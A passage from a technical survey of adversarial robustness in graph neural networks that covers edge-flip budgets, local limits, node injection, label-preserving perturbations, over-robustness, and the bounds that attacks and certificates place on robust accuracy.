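The table shows these for Cora-ML, which has 2,810 nodes and an average degree of 5.68. For the third convention, it assumes the attacked nodes are a random tenth of the graph, or 281 nodes. The last two columns give the new neighbours' share of the average the classifier takes at one node, assuming the attacker uses the whole budget to add edges to that node and the classifier takes a plain average over the node and its neighbours, as in the four-account example. This share is k/(d + 1 + k) for k new edges at a node of degree d.

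| Budget | Flips allowed | New neighbours' share, degree 2 | New neighbours' share, degree 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number: 10 | 10 | 77% | 16% |
| 5% of all edges | 399 | 99% | 89% |
| 5% of edges touching attacked nodes | 75 | 96% | 60% |
| 5% of half the attacked nodes' degree sum | 39 | 93% | 43% |
| 100% of the target's degree | 2 or 50 | 40% | 50% |
| Target's degree plus two | 4 or 52 | 57% | 50% |

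Ten flips can transform the neighbourhood of a node of degree 2 but are a modest change for a node of degree 50. A budget tied to degree makes the relative changes more similar. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the budget needed to misclassify a single node is usually proportional to its degree, which supports this choice. Under Zügner and colleagues' budget, with retraining after the attack, 0.3% of targets with one to five neighbours were still classified correctly, compared with 5% of those with at least a hundred. The gap would probably have been much wider with a fixed number of flips.

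The middle rows matter for attacks on a whole test set. A 5% budget allows about 1.4 flips per test node if the percentage refers to all edges, but only one flip for every seven test nodes under Gosch and colleagues' formula. Accuracies under the two budgets are therefore not comparable, even on the same graph and the same network.

If an attack targets only one node, a budget set as a percentage of the edges touching attacked nodes becomes a percentage of that node's degree, and small percentages stop being useful. At 5%, Akhondzadeh and colleagues' formula would allow two edge flips at a node of degree 50 and none at a node of degree 2.

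### How many graphs a budget allows

Without a budget, the attacker can include or exclude each fragile edge independently, which gives 2^|F| graphs. With a budget of B flips and no local limits, the number of admissible graphs is

$$|\Phi(G)| = \sum_{k=0}^{B} \binom{|F|}{k}$$

where the term for k = 0 is the clean graph. Treated as an undirected graph, Cora-ML has 3,946,645 pairs of nodes. The table compares an attacker who may flip any of them with one who may only delete existing edges and one who may only flip pairs that include a single target node.

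| Budget | Any pair | Deletions only | Pairs that include the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flip | 3,946,646 | 7,982 | 2,810 |
| 2 flips | 7.8 trillion | 31.9 million | 3,946,646 |
| 5 flips | 8.0 × 10³⁰ | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |

A computer that tested a million graphs per second would check every possible flip in four seconds, every pair of flips in about three months, and every set of five flips in about 250 million billion years. Restricting the attacker to pairs that include the target cuts the time for five flips to 46 years, which is still too long, and rules out influence attacks. With a budget of 399 flips anywhere in the graph, the number of admissible graphs has 1,766 digits.

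These counts include many graphs in which the flips cannot affect a given node's prediction because they lie outside its receptive field. They also weight all flips equally, although a few are far more damaging than the rest. The number of graphs does not by itself rule out a proof that covers many of them at once.

### Local limits on each node

A global budget limits the total number of edge flips but not where they go. On Cora-ML, an attacker with 399 flips could use them all to add links to a paper with two neighbours, so that only two of its 401 links would be original.

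An attacker who wants many errors would use the budget more efficiently, but would still do something similar on a smaller scale. According to Gosch and colleagues, most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three neighbours. Replacing both neighbours of a degree-2 node takes two deletions and two additions, so 399 flips are enough to give 99 such nodes entirely new neighbourhoods. When Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN under only a global budget, most of the successfully attacked nodes had more edges changed than their original degree.

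The problem is worse for robust accuracy, which is measured for each node separately. The attacker can use the full global budget against each one, so a budget that seems reasonable for a whole test set is far too large for a single node.

Gosch and colleagues add a local budget, which limits the edge changes at each node to half its degree, rounded down. A node of degree 50 can gain or lose at most 25 edges, and a node of degree 2 only one. A node with one neighbour has a budget of zero, so no edges can be added or removed there. On arXiv, a much larger citation graph, they use a quarter of the degree, which protects every node with up to three neighbours from direct changes. An attack can still change the prediction for a protected node through its neighbours. High robust accuracy under this rule partly reflects how many nodes the rule protects from direct attack.

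The local limits made a clear difference at larger budgets. On Cora-ML, a GCN classified 82.5% of the test nodes correctly on the clean graph. With a global budget of 25%, as Gosch and colleagues count it, an attack without local limits lowered this to 38.0%, and one with them lowered it to 48.5%. At 10%, the two attacks left accuracy at 57.4% and 59.2%. Part of the gap could come from the different ways the two attacks choose which edges to flip. On one set of artificial graphs, the attack with local limits lowered accuracy slightly more on average (to 45.1%, against 47.1% without them), even though the attack without limits is allowed to produce all the same graphs.

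Local limits also affect what a model learns when it is trained against attacks. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN on Karate Club, a small social network, against an attacker with only a global budget, and the model learned to almost ignore the edges. When they added local limits during training, the model became robust while still using the edges.

Papers define local limits in several ways. Bojchevski and Günnemann cap the number of changed edges at a node, and contrast this with earlier work on PageRank that caps the node's total number of edges after the attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe their constraint as a cap on how much a node's degree may grow. Taken literally, this would let an attacker replace all of a node's neighbours, since the degree would stay the same, while a cap on changed edges would count every deletion and addition.

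None of these limits guarantees that the node's true label stays the same. A global budget is still needed alongside a local one, since an attacker could otherwise use up the allowance at every node in the graph. But a global budget also makes robustness harder to prove. Bojchevski and Günnemann show that it makes finding the worst admissible graph NP-hard in general, even for their PageRank model.

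### Separate limits for additions and deletions

A single budget treats adding an edge and deleting one as equally easy. In practice a fraudster can make a new payment but may be unable to erase an old one from the bank's records. Additions are also far more numerous: a node of degree 2 in Cora-ML can lose only two edges but could gain 2,807. Some threat models therefore set two limits:

$$|\tilde E \setminus E| \le r_+ \qquad \text{and} \qquad |E \setminus \tilde E| \le r_-$$

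Here r₊ is the most edges the attacker may add and r₋ is the most they may delete. Setting r₊ to zero gives the deletion-only attacker, and setting r₋ to zero gives the addition-only attacker. Gosch and colleagues use such limits to certify predictions, with one test for up to three additions and another for up to five deletions. Passing both tests does not show that a prediction would survive three additions and five deletions together, because neither test includes graphs with both kinds of change.

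The notation is easy to misread because the order of the limits varies between papers. Gosch and colleagues write (0, 3) for no deletions and three additions, while Akhondzadeh and colleagues use the subscript 0,3 for no additions and three deletions.

### Budgets for small graphs

Graph classification has no target node whose degree could set the budget, so the budget is either a fixed number of flips or a share of each graph's edges. If it is a share, rounding matters for small graphs. Molecules in MUTAG, a standard dataset, average about 18 atoms and 20 bonds. A 5% budget, rounded down, allows one flip in a molecule with 20 bonds and none in a molecule with fewer.

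*PEANUT* sets each graph's budget as a percentage of its edges, so the budget depends on how edges are counted. For MUTAG, it reports an average of 57.52 edges per molecule, which matches counting each bond in both directions and adding an edge from each atom to itself. Its 5% budget is therefore an average of 2.88 edges, or about 14% of the actual bonds.

Molecules have much smaller admissible sets than citation networks. A molecule with 18 atoms has 153 pairs of atoms, so a budget of five flips allows about 677 million graphs. A molecule with 20 bonds has only 1,048,576 possible sets of deletions, even with no budget, and a computer could try them all. This is one reason exact proofs are more practical for small graphs, particularly against deletions. Liu and colleagues also handle additions, but only when the fragile set is of moderate size.

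### Adding new nodes

All the sets so far keep the nodes of the clean graph. Under node injection, the attacker instead connects new nodes to the old ones, as when a fraudster opens fake accounts. With n original nodes and n_v injected ones, the perturbed matrix in *PEANUT* is

$$A_p = \begin{pmatrix} A & A_v \\ A_v^{\top} & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The block A is unchanged, A_v holds the edges between original and injected nodes, and the zero block means that no two injected nodes share an edge. For node classification, one can describe this using fragile edges by adding n_v isolated nodes to the clean graph, then making all their possible edges to the original nodes fragile and every existing edge fixed.

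Injection needs a limit on the number of new nodes as well as on their edges. *PEANUT* limits the new nodes to a fraction r of the original nodes, which at 1% gives 27 new nodes on Cora. It limits the sum of the squared edge weights in A_v to r times the number of nodes times the average degree, or about 132 in this case. (A table in the paper lists this number as Δ, though the formulas make it Δ².) If every new edge has weight 1, the sum of squares is just the number of edges. But the attack allows fractional weights, and an edge of weight 0.1 uses only 0.01 of the budget, so a hundred of these edges use as much of it as one edge of weight 1 and have ten times the total weight. The budget therefore doesn't limit how many nodes the attacker reaches, and a system that accepts only zeros and ones would reject the attack.

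The paper also tests a version with whole edges, which gives each injected node at least one edge. On small graphs, this can exceed the nominal budget. For example, ten new nodes in an average MUTAG molecule need ten edges, while the 5% budget is 2.88 edges.

On Cora, the weighted attack lowered the 86.9% accuracy of a two-layer linear GCN by less than one percentage point with a 1% budget, by 41.6 points with 5%, and by 58.7 points with 10%. Two injected nodes lowered accuracy by only 0.07 points when the attacker edited A, but by 59.2 points when the attacker could write directly into the rescaled matrix that a GCN computes from A. An existing edge between two nodes with five neighbours each has a weight of about 0.2 in the rescaled matrix, so a limit that counts a weight of 1 as one edge allows much larger changes there relative to existing edges.

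New nodes also have features, which neither limit covers. The attack sets them to zero by default. On Cora, injecting 5% new nodes with zero features lowered the accuracy of GraphSAGE, a network that averages over neighbours, by 3.1 points. Injecting the same number of nodes under the same edge budget, but with random positive features scaled to the average size of the real ones, lowered accuracy by 54.5 points.

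## Whether an allowed change keeps the true label

Robust accuracy scores every prediction against y, the correct class on the clean graph. This is fair only if y is also the correct class on every other graph in the admissible set. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, make this hidden premise explicit with an imaginary oracle Ω, which gives the true label that a graph implies for a node v:

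$$\Omega(\tilde G)_v = \Omega(G)_v \quad \text{for every } \tilde G \in \Phi(G)$$

A person can look at two images and confirm that both show a cat, but nobody can inspect a citation network with thousands of papers this way. Common budgets are also large enough to replace all of a node's neighbours.

### Two definitions of an equivalent graph

Dai and colleagues built the premise into their definition of an attack. Their equivalence indicator 𝓘(G, G̃, c) is 1 if G and G̃ should have the same label for target c, and the attacker may only produce graphs for which it is 1. In its first form, the indicator uses a gold-standard classifier f*, which always gives the true label:

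$$\mathcal I(G,\tilde G,c) = \mathbf 1\big[f^*(G,c) = f^*(\tilde G,c)\big]$$

Most tasks have no such classifier, so the second form requires "small modifications" instead:

$$\mathcal I(G,\tilde G,c) = \mathbf 1\big[\,|(E\setminus\tilde E)\cup(\tilde E\setminus E)| < m\,\big]\cdot \mathbf 1\big[\tilde E \subseteq \mathcal N(G,b)\big]$$

The first factor limits the number of edge flips. In the second, 𝒩(G, b) is the set of node pairs at most b steps apart in the clean graph, so a new edge can only join nodes that were already close. Dai and colleagues give the example of a friendship network, where gaining many friends at once or befriending someone with no friends in common would look suspicious. Setting b = 2 rules out new friendships between people with no friends in common. It would also have ruled out the edge 1–4 in the four-account example, because no path connected accounts 1 and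 4.

The gold-standard form checks whether a change keeps the true label, while the small-modifications form assumes that a few nearby changes do. On citation graphs, Dai and colleagues let the attacker delete only one edge, because most papers there have few links and a second deletion might change the true label. Even with these limits, they judged one of the GCN's errors reasonable when they inspected individual attacks. The deleted edge had connected the target to a large community of nodes of the same class two steps away.

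### Tasks with a computable label

The gold-standard form requires a task whose answer a computer can work out exactly, so Dai and colleagues labelled each random graph in their experiment with its number of connected components, or separate pieces. The gold-standard classifier traverses the graph and counts them. Adding an edge within a component leaves the count unchanged, while adding one between two components lowers it by one. Deleting an edge raises the count only if that edge was the sole link between two parts of a component. The attacker had to discard any flip that changed the count, so every successful attack caused a real error.

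The table shows accuracy on 1,500 test graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, for networks with two to five steps of message passing.

| Attack | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Random valid flips | 79% | 92% | 95% | 98% |
| Largest gradients | 69% | 65% | 96% | 98% |
| Genetic search | 40% | 39% | 65% | 86% |
| Reinforcement learning | 43% | 42% | 70% | 91% |

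More steps seem to help here, but not on larger graphs. With 40 to 50 nodes, the genetic search lowered accuracy to 60% for the two-step network and 42% for the five-step one, although the five-step network was more accurate on clean graphs. In one case, the attack added an edge to a graph with a single component and the network predicted two components, even though adding an edge can never split a graph.

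*Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Campi, Gosch and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to networks that count small patterns, such as triangles and cycles of four nodes. After each flip, the attack recounts the patterns near the changed edge, so the correct answer is always available. The paper compares three sets of admissible graphs. The largest contains every graph within the budget, and the attack scores each prediction against the new count. The count-preserving set contains only graphs with the same count as the original. The subgraph-preserving set also requires the patterns to stay in place, since a flip can destroy one cycle and create another.

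An attack succeeds if the network's output rounds to the correct count on the clean graph but to a wrong one on the perturbed graph, and the error more than doubles. Campi and colleagues attacked I²-GNN, which in theory can count any four-node pattern. For four-node cycles, the success rate averaged over budgets was 88% in the largest set, 76% in the count-preserving set and 66% in the subgraph-preserving set. For triangles, it was 20% in the largest set and zero in the other two. So most of the weakness on cycles remains when the label can't change, but attacks on triangles succeeded only when the count could change.

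### Nettack's test of the degree distribution

Papers in Cora have no computable label of this kind. Zügner and colleagues therefore looked for changes that an observer would not notice. They chose the degree distribution, which records how many nodes have each number of neighbours, because it is the most prominent feature of a graph's structure. In many real networks it roughly follows a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree d is proportional to d^(−α). Nettack compares the clean and perturbed graphs in five steps:

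1. List the degrees of all nodes with at least d_min neighbours, once for each graph, and merge the two lists into a third.
2. Estimate the exponent α for each of the three lists 𝒟, using the approximation

$$\alpha \approx 1 + |\mathcal D| \left[\sum_{d_i \in \mathcal D} \log \frac{d_i}{d_{\min} - \tfrac12}\right]^{-1}$$

3. Compute the log-likelihood l of each list, which measures how well its fitted power law explains the degrees.
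4. Compare the fit of two separate power laws with the fit of a single shared one:

$$\Lambda = 2\,\big[\,l(\mathcal D_{G}) + l(\mathcal D_{\tilde G}) - l(\mathcal D_{\text{both}})\,\big]$$

5. Accept the perturbed graph only if Λ is below about 0.004.

The threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which Λ follows when both samples are large and come from the same power law. A conventional test at the 5% level would flag a change only if Λ exceeded 3.84. Zügner and colleagues argue that someone looking for tampering would rather have false alarms than miss an attack, so they set the threshold low enough that 95% of pairs of samples from the same power law would exceed it.

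This is less strict than it sounds, because the calculation assumes two independent samples. A perturbed graph is a copy of the clean one with a few edges changed, so the two degree lists agree almost everywhere and Λ starts close to zero. The constraint does have some effect, since the degree distribution drifted further from the original when Zügner and colleagues switched it off, but the attack still succeeded with the constraint on.

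### What the degree test misses

An attacker can rewire a graph completely without changing any node's degree. Gosch and colleagues describe replacing two edges, i–j and u–v, with i–v and u–j. All four nodes keep the same number of neighbours, so Λ is exactly zero. If i and j belong to one class and u and v to another, the swap replaces two edges within classes with two edges between them. Repeating such swaps throughout the graph produces one in which nodes mostly link to the other class.

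In the four-account example, the swap replaces the edges 1–2 and 3–4 with 1–4 and 2–3. Every account still has one neighbour, but the one-layer average falls from 1 to −3.5 for account 1 and from 1 to −0.5 for account 2, so the model classifies both fraudsters as honest.

A stricter test could also check the degrees of the two nodes that each edge joins. It would not detect swaps in which i and u have equal degrees and j and v do too, which are easy to find in a graph where most nodes have only a few neighbours.

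Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much such constraints weaken an attack. They examined Nettack's measure and three others, based on degrees, on links among a node's neighbours and on how similar a node's features are to its neighbours'. Their attack on Cora first generates four times as many candidate edges as the budget allows, then adds the ones that raise the chosen measure least. This lowered the measures by 64% to 100% compared with an ordinary attack of the same size. The attack became at most two percentage points less effective, and it became slightly more effective when the chosen measure was Nettack's.

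All four measures stayed near zero until the attacker had added edges equal to between 5% and 12% of the graph's original edge count. None became statistically significant at the conventional 5% level below 10% added edges. Nettack uses a much lower threshold, which the attack would cross with fewer added edges.

Jo and colleagues propose a neural network that learns to score how suspicious each edge looks. On Cora, after a gradient attack added 10% more edges, the network ranked a random attack edge as more suspicious than a random original edge about 87% of the time. These scores can help a defender remove added edges, but they don't establish whether those edges changed the target's true label, because an edge's effect on the label need not match how suspicious it looks.

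### Graphs with a known best answer

Gosch and colleagues test the premise on artificial graphs whose generating process they know. They use a contextual stochastic block model, which assigns each of 1,000 nodes at random to one of two equally likely classes. Each node's 21 features come from a bell curve centred on its class mean, and the two means are K standard deviations apart. Two nodes share an edge with probability p = 0.63% if they belong to the same class and q = 0.15% if they don't. A node therefore has, on average, about three neighbours from its own class and fewer than one from the other, as in Cora.

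Because the data-generating process is known, the Bayes-optimal classifier is also known. It picks the more likely class given the features, the edges and the known labels, and no classifier can be more accurate on average. Gosch and colleagues use this classifier instead of the oracle as the reference g and treat its prediction as the true label.

The effect of one edge on this answer is easy to calculate. Compared with no edge, an edge to a node of one class multiplies the odds in favour of that class by

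$$\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)} \approx 4.2$$

Suppose a node has three neighbours from its own class and one from the other, and its features favour neither class. If the classes are equally large, the odds that it belongs to its own class are 4.2², or about 18 to 1. Adding two edges to the other class makes the odds even, and adding a third makes them 4.2 to 1 against. Deleting an edge to the node's own class has the same effect as adding one to the other class. Three flips therefore change the true label of this node, which started with four neighbours.

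Informative features make the label harder to change. For a typical node, they multiply the odds in favour of the correct class by about e^(K²/2). At K = 1 this is a smaller effect than that of one edge, but at K = 3 it is about the same as that of three edges.

Gosch and colleagues connected each of their test nodes to as many nodes of the other class as the budget allowed, and checked whether the reference classifier's prediction changed. The table gives the share of nodes whose prediction changed. The first row gives the accuracy of the best possible classifier that uses no edges.

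| | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from features alone | 50.8% | 68.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Label changed, 1 flip | 14.3% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Label changed, 2 flips | 35.9% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| Label changed, 3 flips | 58.5% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Label changed, node's degree | 75.7% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
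| Label changed, degree plus two | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The last row uses the same budget as Zügner and colleagues' experiments. When edges matter for the task, that budget nearly always allows a graph that changes the node's true label. The figures count nodes with at least one such graph, so they don't imply that most admissible graphs change the label.

### Over-robustness

With a reference classifier g, Gosch and colleagues can distinguish a genuine adversarial example from its opposite. In both cases, the tested classifier f agrees with g on the clean graph. The difference lies in which of the two changes its answer for the target node:

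$$\text{Adversarial:}\quad g(\tilde G) = g(G), \quad f(\tilde G) \neq g(G)$$

$$\text{Over-robust:}\quad g(\tilde G) \neq g(G), \quad f(\tilde G) = g(G)$$

A classifier is over-robust at a node if its prediction stays the same on some admissible graph where the node's true label has changed. In the extreme case, a classifier gives the same answer for every input, so it has no adversarial examples but is wrong whenever the true label changes. The model from the earlier section that ignores its input and uses a stored copy of the clean graph also keeps its answer when the true label changes.

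To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues count how many flips each prediction withstands, divide by the node's degree and average over the test nodes. They call this R(f). They then repeat the calculation but stop counting when the true label changes, which gives R(f, g). The over-robust share is

$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

For instance, if a prediction withstands four flips but the label changes at the third, half of its measured robustness is over-robustness.

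The results depend heavily on the attack. Gosch and colleagues first used a deliberately weak one, which connects the target to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. With K = 0.5 and a budget equal to the node's degree, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. For a network that ignores edges, and so never changes its prediction, the share was 35.6%. Under Nettack, the GCN's share was only 11.4%, and at K = 2 it was 0.8%. The same GCN therefore reacts too little to some edges and too much to others.

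One remedy is label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges and combines them with the network's predictions. It lowered the GCN's over-robustness under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9%, without lowering test accuracy. Gosch and colleagues also tried Nettack's degree test on a second kind of artificial graph, whose degrees do follow a power law, and measured nearly the same over-robustness with and without the test.

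The evidence from real graphs is weaker because nobody knows the Bayes-optimal classifier for them. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues added edges from each test paper to similar papers of one other class. For test papers with a single neighbour, the GCN's prediction withstood a median of more than ten added edges. After that many additions, a paper's links seem unlikely to still indicate its original topic, but Gosch and colleagues only conjecture that the most stable predictions on Cora-ML are over-robust.

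### How changed labels affect the two bounds

If an admissible set includes graphs with changed labels, some "successful attacks" are correct predictions. On the artificial graphs with K = 2, Nettack's flips had changed the true label of 79.6% of nodes after it used its full budget of degree plus two. With only two classes, a classifier that has switched its answer on such a graph is right, but a standard evaluation would record an error. The GCN's low over-robustness under Nettack suggests that its predictions usually switched before the label did. A node may therefore be vulnerable even if the final graph is poor evidence of it. Stopping the attack at the first changed prediction would give better evidence.

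Full robustness over such a set is also undesirable. Gosch and colleagues point out that a classifier that withstood every set of three flips at K = 1 would be wrong on about 47% of the graphs they constructed with that budget. A defence that trains a network to keep its answer on all of these graphs therefore trains it to give wrong answers on some of them. They also prove that accuracy and robustness need not conflict if robustness takes changed labels into account. The Bayes-optimal classifier has no adversarial or over-robust examples when it serves as its own reference, so it is optimal for both accuracy and robustness. The proof covers the classification of one newly added node and assumes that the available models include the Bayes-optimal one. The paper leaves open whether ordinary GNNs can represent that classifier.

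Whether an allowed change keeps the true label depends on what the label describes. A fraudster who pays a respectable shop is still a fraudster, even if the payment makes the account look more likely to be honest than fraudulent. The Bayes-optimal classifier for untampered graphs would misclassify this account, while a detector that ignored the payment would be correct. But if a criminal takes over an honest account and uses it for fraud, the account's true label changes, and a detector that still labels it honest is over-robust. When the label is the number of connected components in the graph, the edges determine it, so there is no doubt about when it changes.

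Attacks and certificates are still valid evidence about whether a prediction is stable, even if an allowed change alters the true label. A successful attack proves that some allowed graph changes the prediction, and a certificate proves that none does. Gosch and colleagues also found that strong attacks ranked classifiers in the same order whether or not the measure accounted for changed labels, although the order could differ with weak attacks.

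The two bounds are affected differently if the aim is to measure robustness only on graphs that keep the label. Write Φ_Ω(G) for those graphs. They are a subset of Φ(G), so a prediction that stays correct on all of Φ(G) also stays correct on all of Φ_Ω(G):

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy over } \Phi \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy over } \Phi_\Omega$$

Certified accuracy is therefore still a lower bound, but accuracy under attack may no longer be an upper bound, because the attack may have succeeded only on graphs outside Φ_Ω(G). To guarantee an upper bound, the attacker must reject every flip that changes the label, as Dai and colleagues did when they counted components.

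## Why accuracy under attack is only an upper bound

If every graph in the admissible set Φ(G) keeps the true label, one number decides whether a prediction is robust. This is the worst-case margin, the smallest margin over all the graphs in the set:

$$m_i^* = \min_{\tilde G \in \Phi(G)} m_i(\tilde G)$$

Here m_i(G̃) is the margin of test case i on the perturbed graph G̃, and a test case is either a node or, in graph classification, a whole graph. The prediction is robust if the worst-case margin is positive. A margin of zero is a tie, which counts as an error here. Robust accuracy is the share of the n test cases with a positive worst-case margin:

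$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf 1\big[m_i^* > 0\big]$$

Admissible sets usually contain far too many graphs to compute the minimum margin directly. An attack gives the margin on one of these graphs, which is at least as large as the minimum. A certificate proves that the minimum is positive, usually without checking the graphs one by one.

### The two inequalities

Each test case i has three numbers, each either 0 or 1. c_i is 1 if the prediction is correct on the clean graph and has a certificate, r_i is 1 if the prediction is robust, and a_i is 1 if the prediction is correct on the graph the attack returned.

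If c_i = 1, the prediction starts out correct and no admissible graph changes it. It is therefore correct on all of them, so r_i = 1. If r_i = 1, the prediction is correct on every admissible graph. The attack's graph is one of these, so a_i = 1. In every case c_i ≤ r_i ≤ a_i, and averaging over the test cases gives

$$\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i c_i}_{\text{certified accuracy}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i r_i}_{\text{robust accuracy}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i a_i}_{\text{accuracy under attack}}$$

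Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy no matter how the attack searches. Even an attack that returns the clean graph unchanged gives a valid upper bound, the clean accuracy. Likewise, a certification method that never certifies anything gives a valid lower bound of 0%. Better attacks and certification methods bring the two bounds closer together.

A prediction is robust if *every* admissible graph leaves it correct. A single graph that makes it wrong therefore proves that it is not robust, and anyone can check that graph by running the classifier once. A failed attack shows only that the prediction is correct on the graphs it tested. Even if it tested a million, the rest of the admissible set remains unexamined. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a "negative goal" in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* because a defender has to show that no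 attack works. Liu and colleagues make the same point about graph classifiers when they explain why they verify networks instead of attacking them.

Certificates, by contrast, can underestimate robustness. A certificate is conclusive, but the lack of one may only mean that the proof method was too weak. Schuchardt and colleagues describe the robustness of an uncertified prediction as "merely unknown".

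Mujkanovic and colleagues use the asymmetry in a quick test for new defences. They published the perturbed graphs that had done the most damage to seven existing defences, so that others can run a new model on them. If even one of these graphs eliminates the model's claimed gain in robustness, the claim is refuted without a new attack. But passing the test proves little. One of the seven defences, SVD-GCN, simplifies the adjacency matrix before passing it to a GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had left out the graphs they designed against it, which greatly reduce its accuracy.

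### A greedy attack that misses the damaging graph

Suppose a classifier averages a target's own score with its neighbours' scores. It is correct if the average is positive, so the average is the margin. The target's score is −1, and it has two neighbours, each with a score of +4. The attacker can delete the edge to either neighbour or add edges to new neighbours, each with a score of −2. The table lists every kind of graph the attacker can reach with up to two flips.

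| Flips | Change | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2.33 |
| 1 | Delete one neighbour | 1.5 |
| 1 | Add one neighbour | 1.25 |
| 2 | Add two neighbours | 0.6 |
| 2 | Add one neighbour, delete one | 0.33 |
| 2 | Delete both neighbours | −1 |

At each step, a greedy attack makes the single flip that lowers the average most, until the budget runs out. With a budget of two, it first adds a neighbour, which lowers the average to 1.25, whereas deleting one would lower it only to 1.5. Deleting an original neighbour would then give 0.33 and adding another new one would give 0.6, so it deletes, but the average is still positive and the attack fails.

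Deleting both original neighbours would have succeeded, since it leaves the target with only its own score of −1. The greedy attack missed this graph because deleting just one neighbour lowers the margin less than another available move does. It found a margin of 0.33, but the worst-case margin is −1.

With a budget of one, the attacker can reach only the first three rows. The lowest average among them is 1.25, which proves that the prediction is robust at this budget. The greedy attack fails here, but it also fails at a budget of two, where the prediction is not robust.

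### From one prediction to a test set

Suppose a test set has 100 nodes and the classifier labels 85 of them correctly on the clean graph. An attack causes errors on 30 of these 85, and a certificate covers 40 of the remaining 55.

| Status of the node | Number of nodes |
|---|---|
| Already wrong on the clean graph | 15 |
| Correct, but the attack causes an error | 30 |
| Correct and certified | 40 |
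| Correct, neither broken nor certified | 15 |

Accuracy under attack is 55% and certified accuracy is 40%, so robust accuracy lies between 40% and 55%. The gap consists of the 15 undecided nodes. A stronger attack might break some of them and a stronger certificate might prove others robust, but neither can change the result for nodes already broken or certified.

Many papers report the attack success rate instead, which here is 30/85, or 35.3%. If accuracy under attack counts only nodes that were also correct before the attack, the two figures are related by

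$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

A perfect attack would break every node that is correct but not robust. There are between 30 and 45 such nodes, so its success rate would be between 35.3% and 52.9%. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on the perfect attack's success rate.

An attack can have a low success rate even when accuracy under attack is low. If a classifier labels 60 of 100 nodes correctly and the attack makes it mislabel 18 of those 60, the success rate is 30%, but accuracy under attack is 42%.

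The direction also reverses if a paper measures errors instead of correct answers. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define adversarial risk as the expected loss when each input is replaced by the worst one nearby. In the notation for graphs, with ℓ for the loss and G̃_atk for the graph the attack returns, the true and measured risks are

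$$L = \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\tilde G\in\Phi(G)} \ell(\tilde G)\Big], \qquad \hat L = \mathbb E\big[\ell(\tilde G_{\text{atk}})\big] \le L$$

If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, L is 1 minus robust accuracy. An upper bound on robust accuracy is therefore a lower bound on risk. In the example, the measured risk is 45% and the true risk lies between 45% and 60%.

Uesato and colleagues call the difference L − L̂ the model's obscurity to that attack. For example, PixelDefend, a defence for image classifiers, had an accuracy of 75% in the original type of evaluation but less than 10% under a stronger search, so its obscurity to the original attack was more than 65 percentage points.

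A larger test set does not remove this error. Unlike ordinary test accuracy, which is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on new data, measured adversarial risk is biased downwards, so more test cases only give a more precise estimate of the biased value. Sampling also gives an accuracy of 55% on 100 nodes a standard error of about five points as an estimate for the wider population, although the inequalities hold exactly for those 100 nodes.

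### Single deletions, where the true value is known

An exhaustive search tries every graph in the admissible set, so it is both a perfect attack and a certificate, and the three accuracies become equal. Dai and colleagues ran such a search on a GCN, where the attacker could delete one edge within two steps of the target. The table compares exhaustive search with four other ways to choose the edge. Citeseer, Cora and PubMed are citation networks with 1,000 test papers each, and Finance is the graph of e-commerce transactions, with 812 test cases.

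| Dataset | Clean | Random deletion | Gradient | Genetic search | Reinforcement learning | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.6% | 67.6% | 63.0% | 63.7% | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| Cora | 81.0% | 78.5% | 71.3% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 70.7% |
| PubMed | 79.9% | 79.0% | 72.4% | 72.3% | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| Finance | 88.7% | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.0% | 85.4% | 85.2% |

On Cora, the gradient attack overstates robust accuracy by 0.6 points, or six papers out of 1,000. Its success rate is 12.0%, compared with 12.7% for the exhaustive search. Random deletion is furthest from the true value on every dataset, but none of the other three methods is consistently the closest. Reinforcement learning comes closest on Finance but does worst of the three on PubMed, where it overstates robust accuracy by one point.

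The gaps were mostly wider on Dai and colleagues' second test sets, where the attacker could not query the classifier. On Cora, the upper bound was 75.0% and the true figure was 70.8%, a gap of 4.2 points, or 21 of the 500 papers. The gap was 3.4 points on Citeseer and 3.0 on PubMed, but only 0.2 on Finance.

The exhaustive search showed that the GCN was almost equally robust on Cora's two test sets, at 70.7% and 70.8%. Without it, a reader might conclude from the accuracies under attack, 71.3% and 75.0%, that the GCN was noticeably more robust on one of them. The difference between those accuracies came from what the attacker could do.

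These gaps are probably smaller than usual. Choosing one deletion near the target is about the easiest search in a graph attack, and it can't miss a combination of flips, as happened with the pair of deletions in the greedy example. Larger budgets make the search harder and an exhaustive check impractical, so nobody can measure the gap in the same way.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

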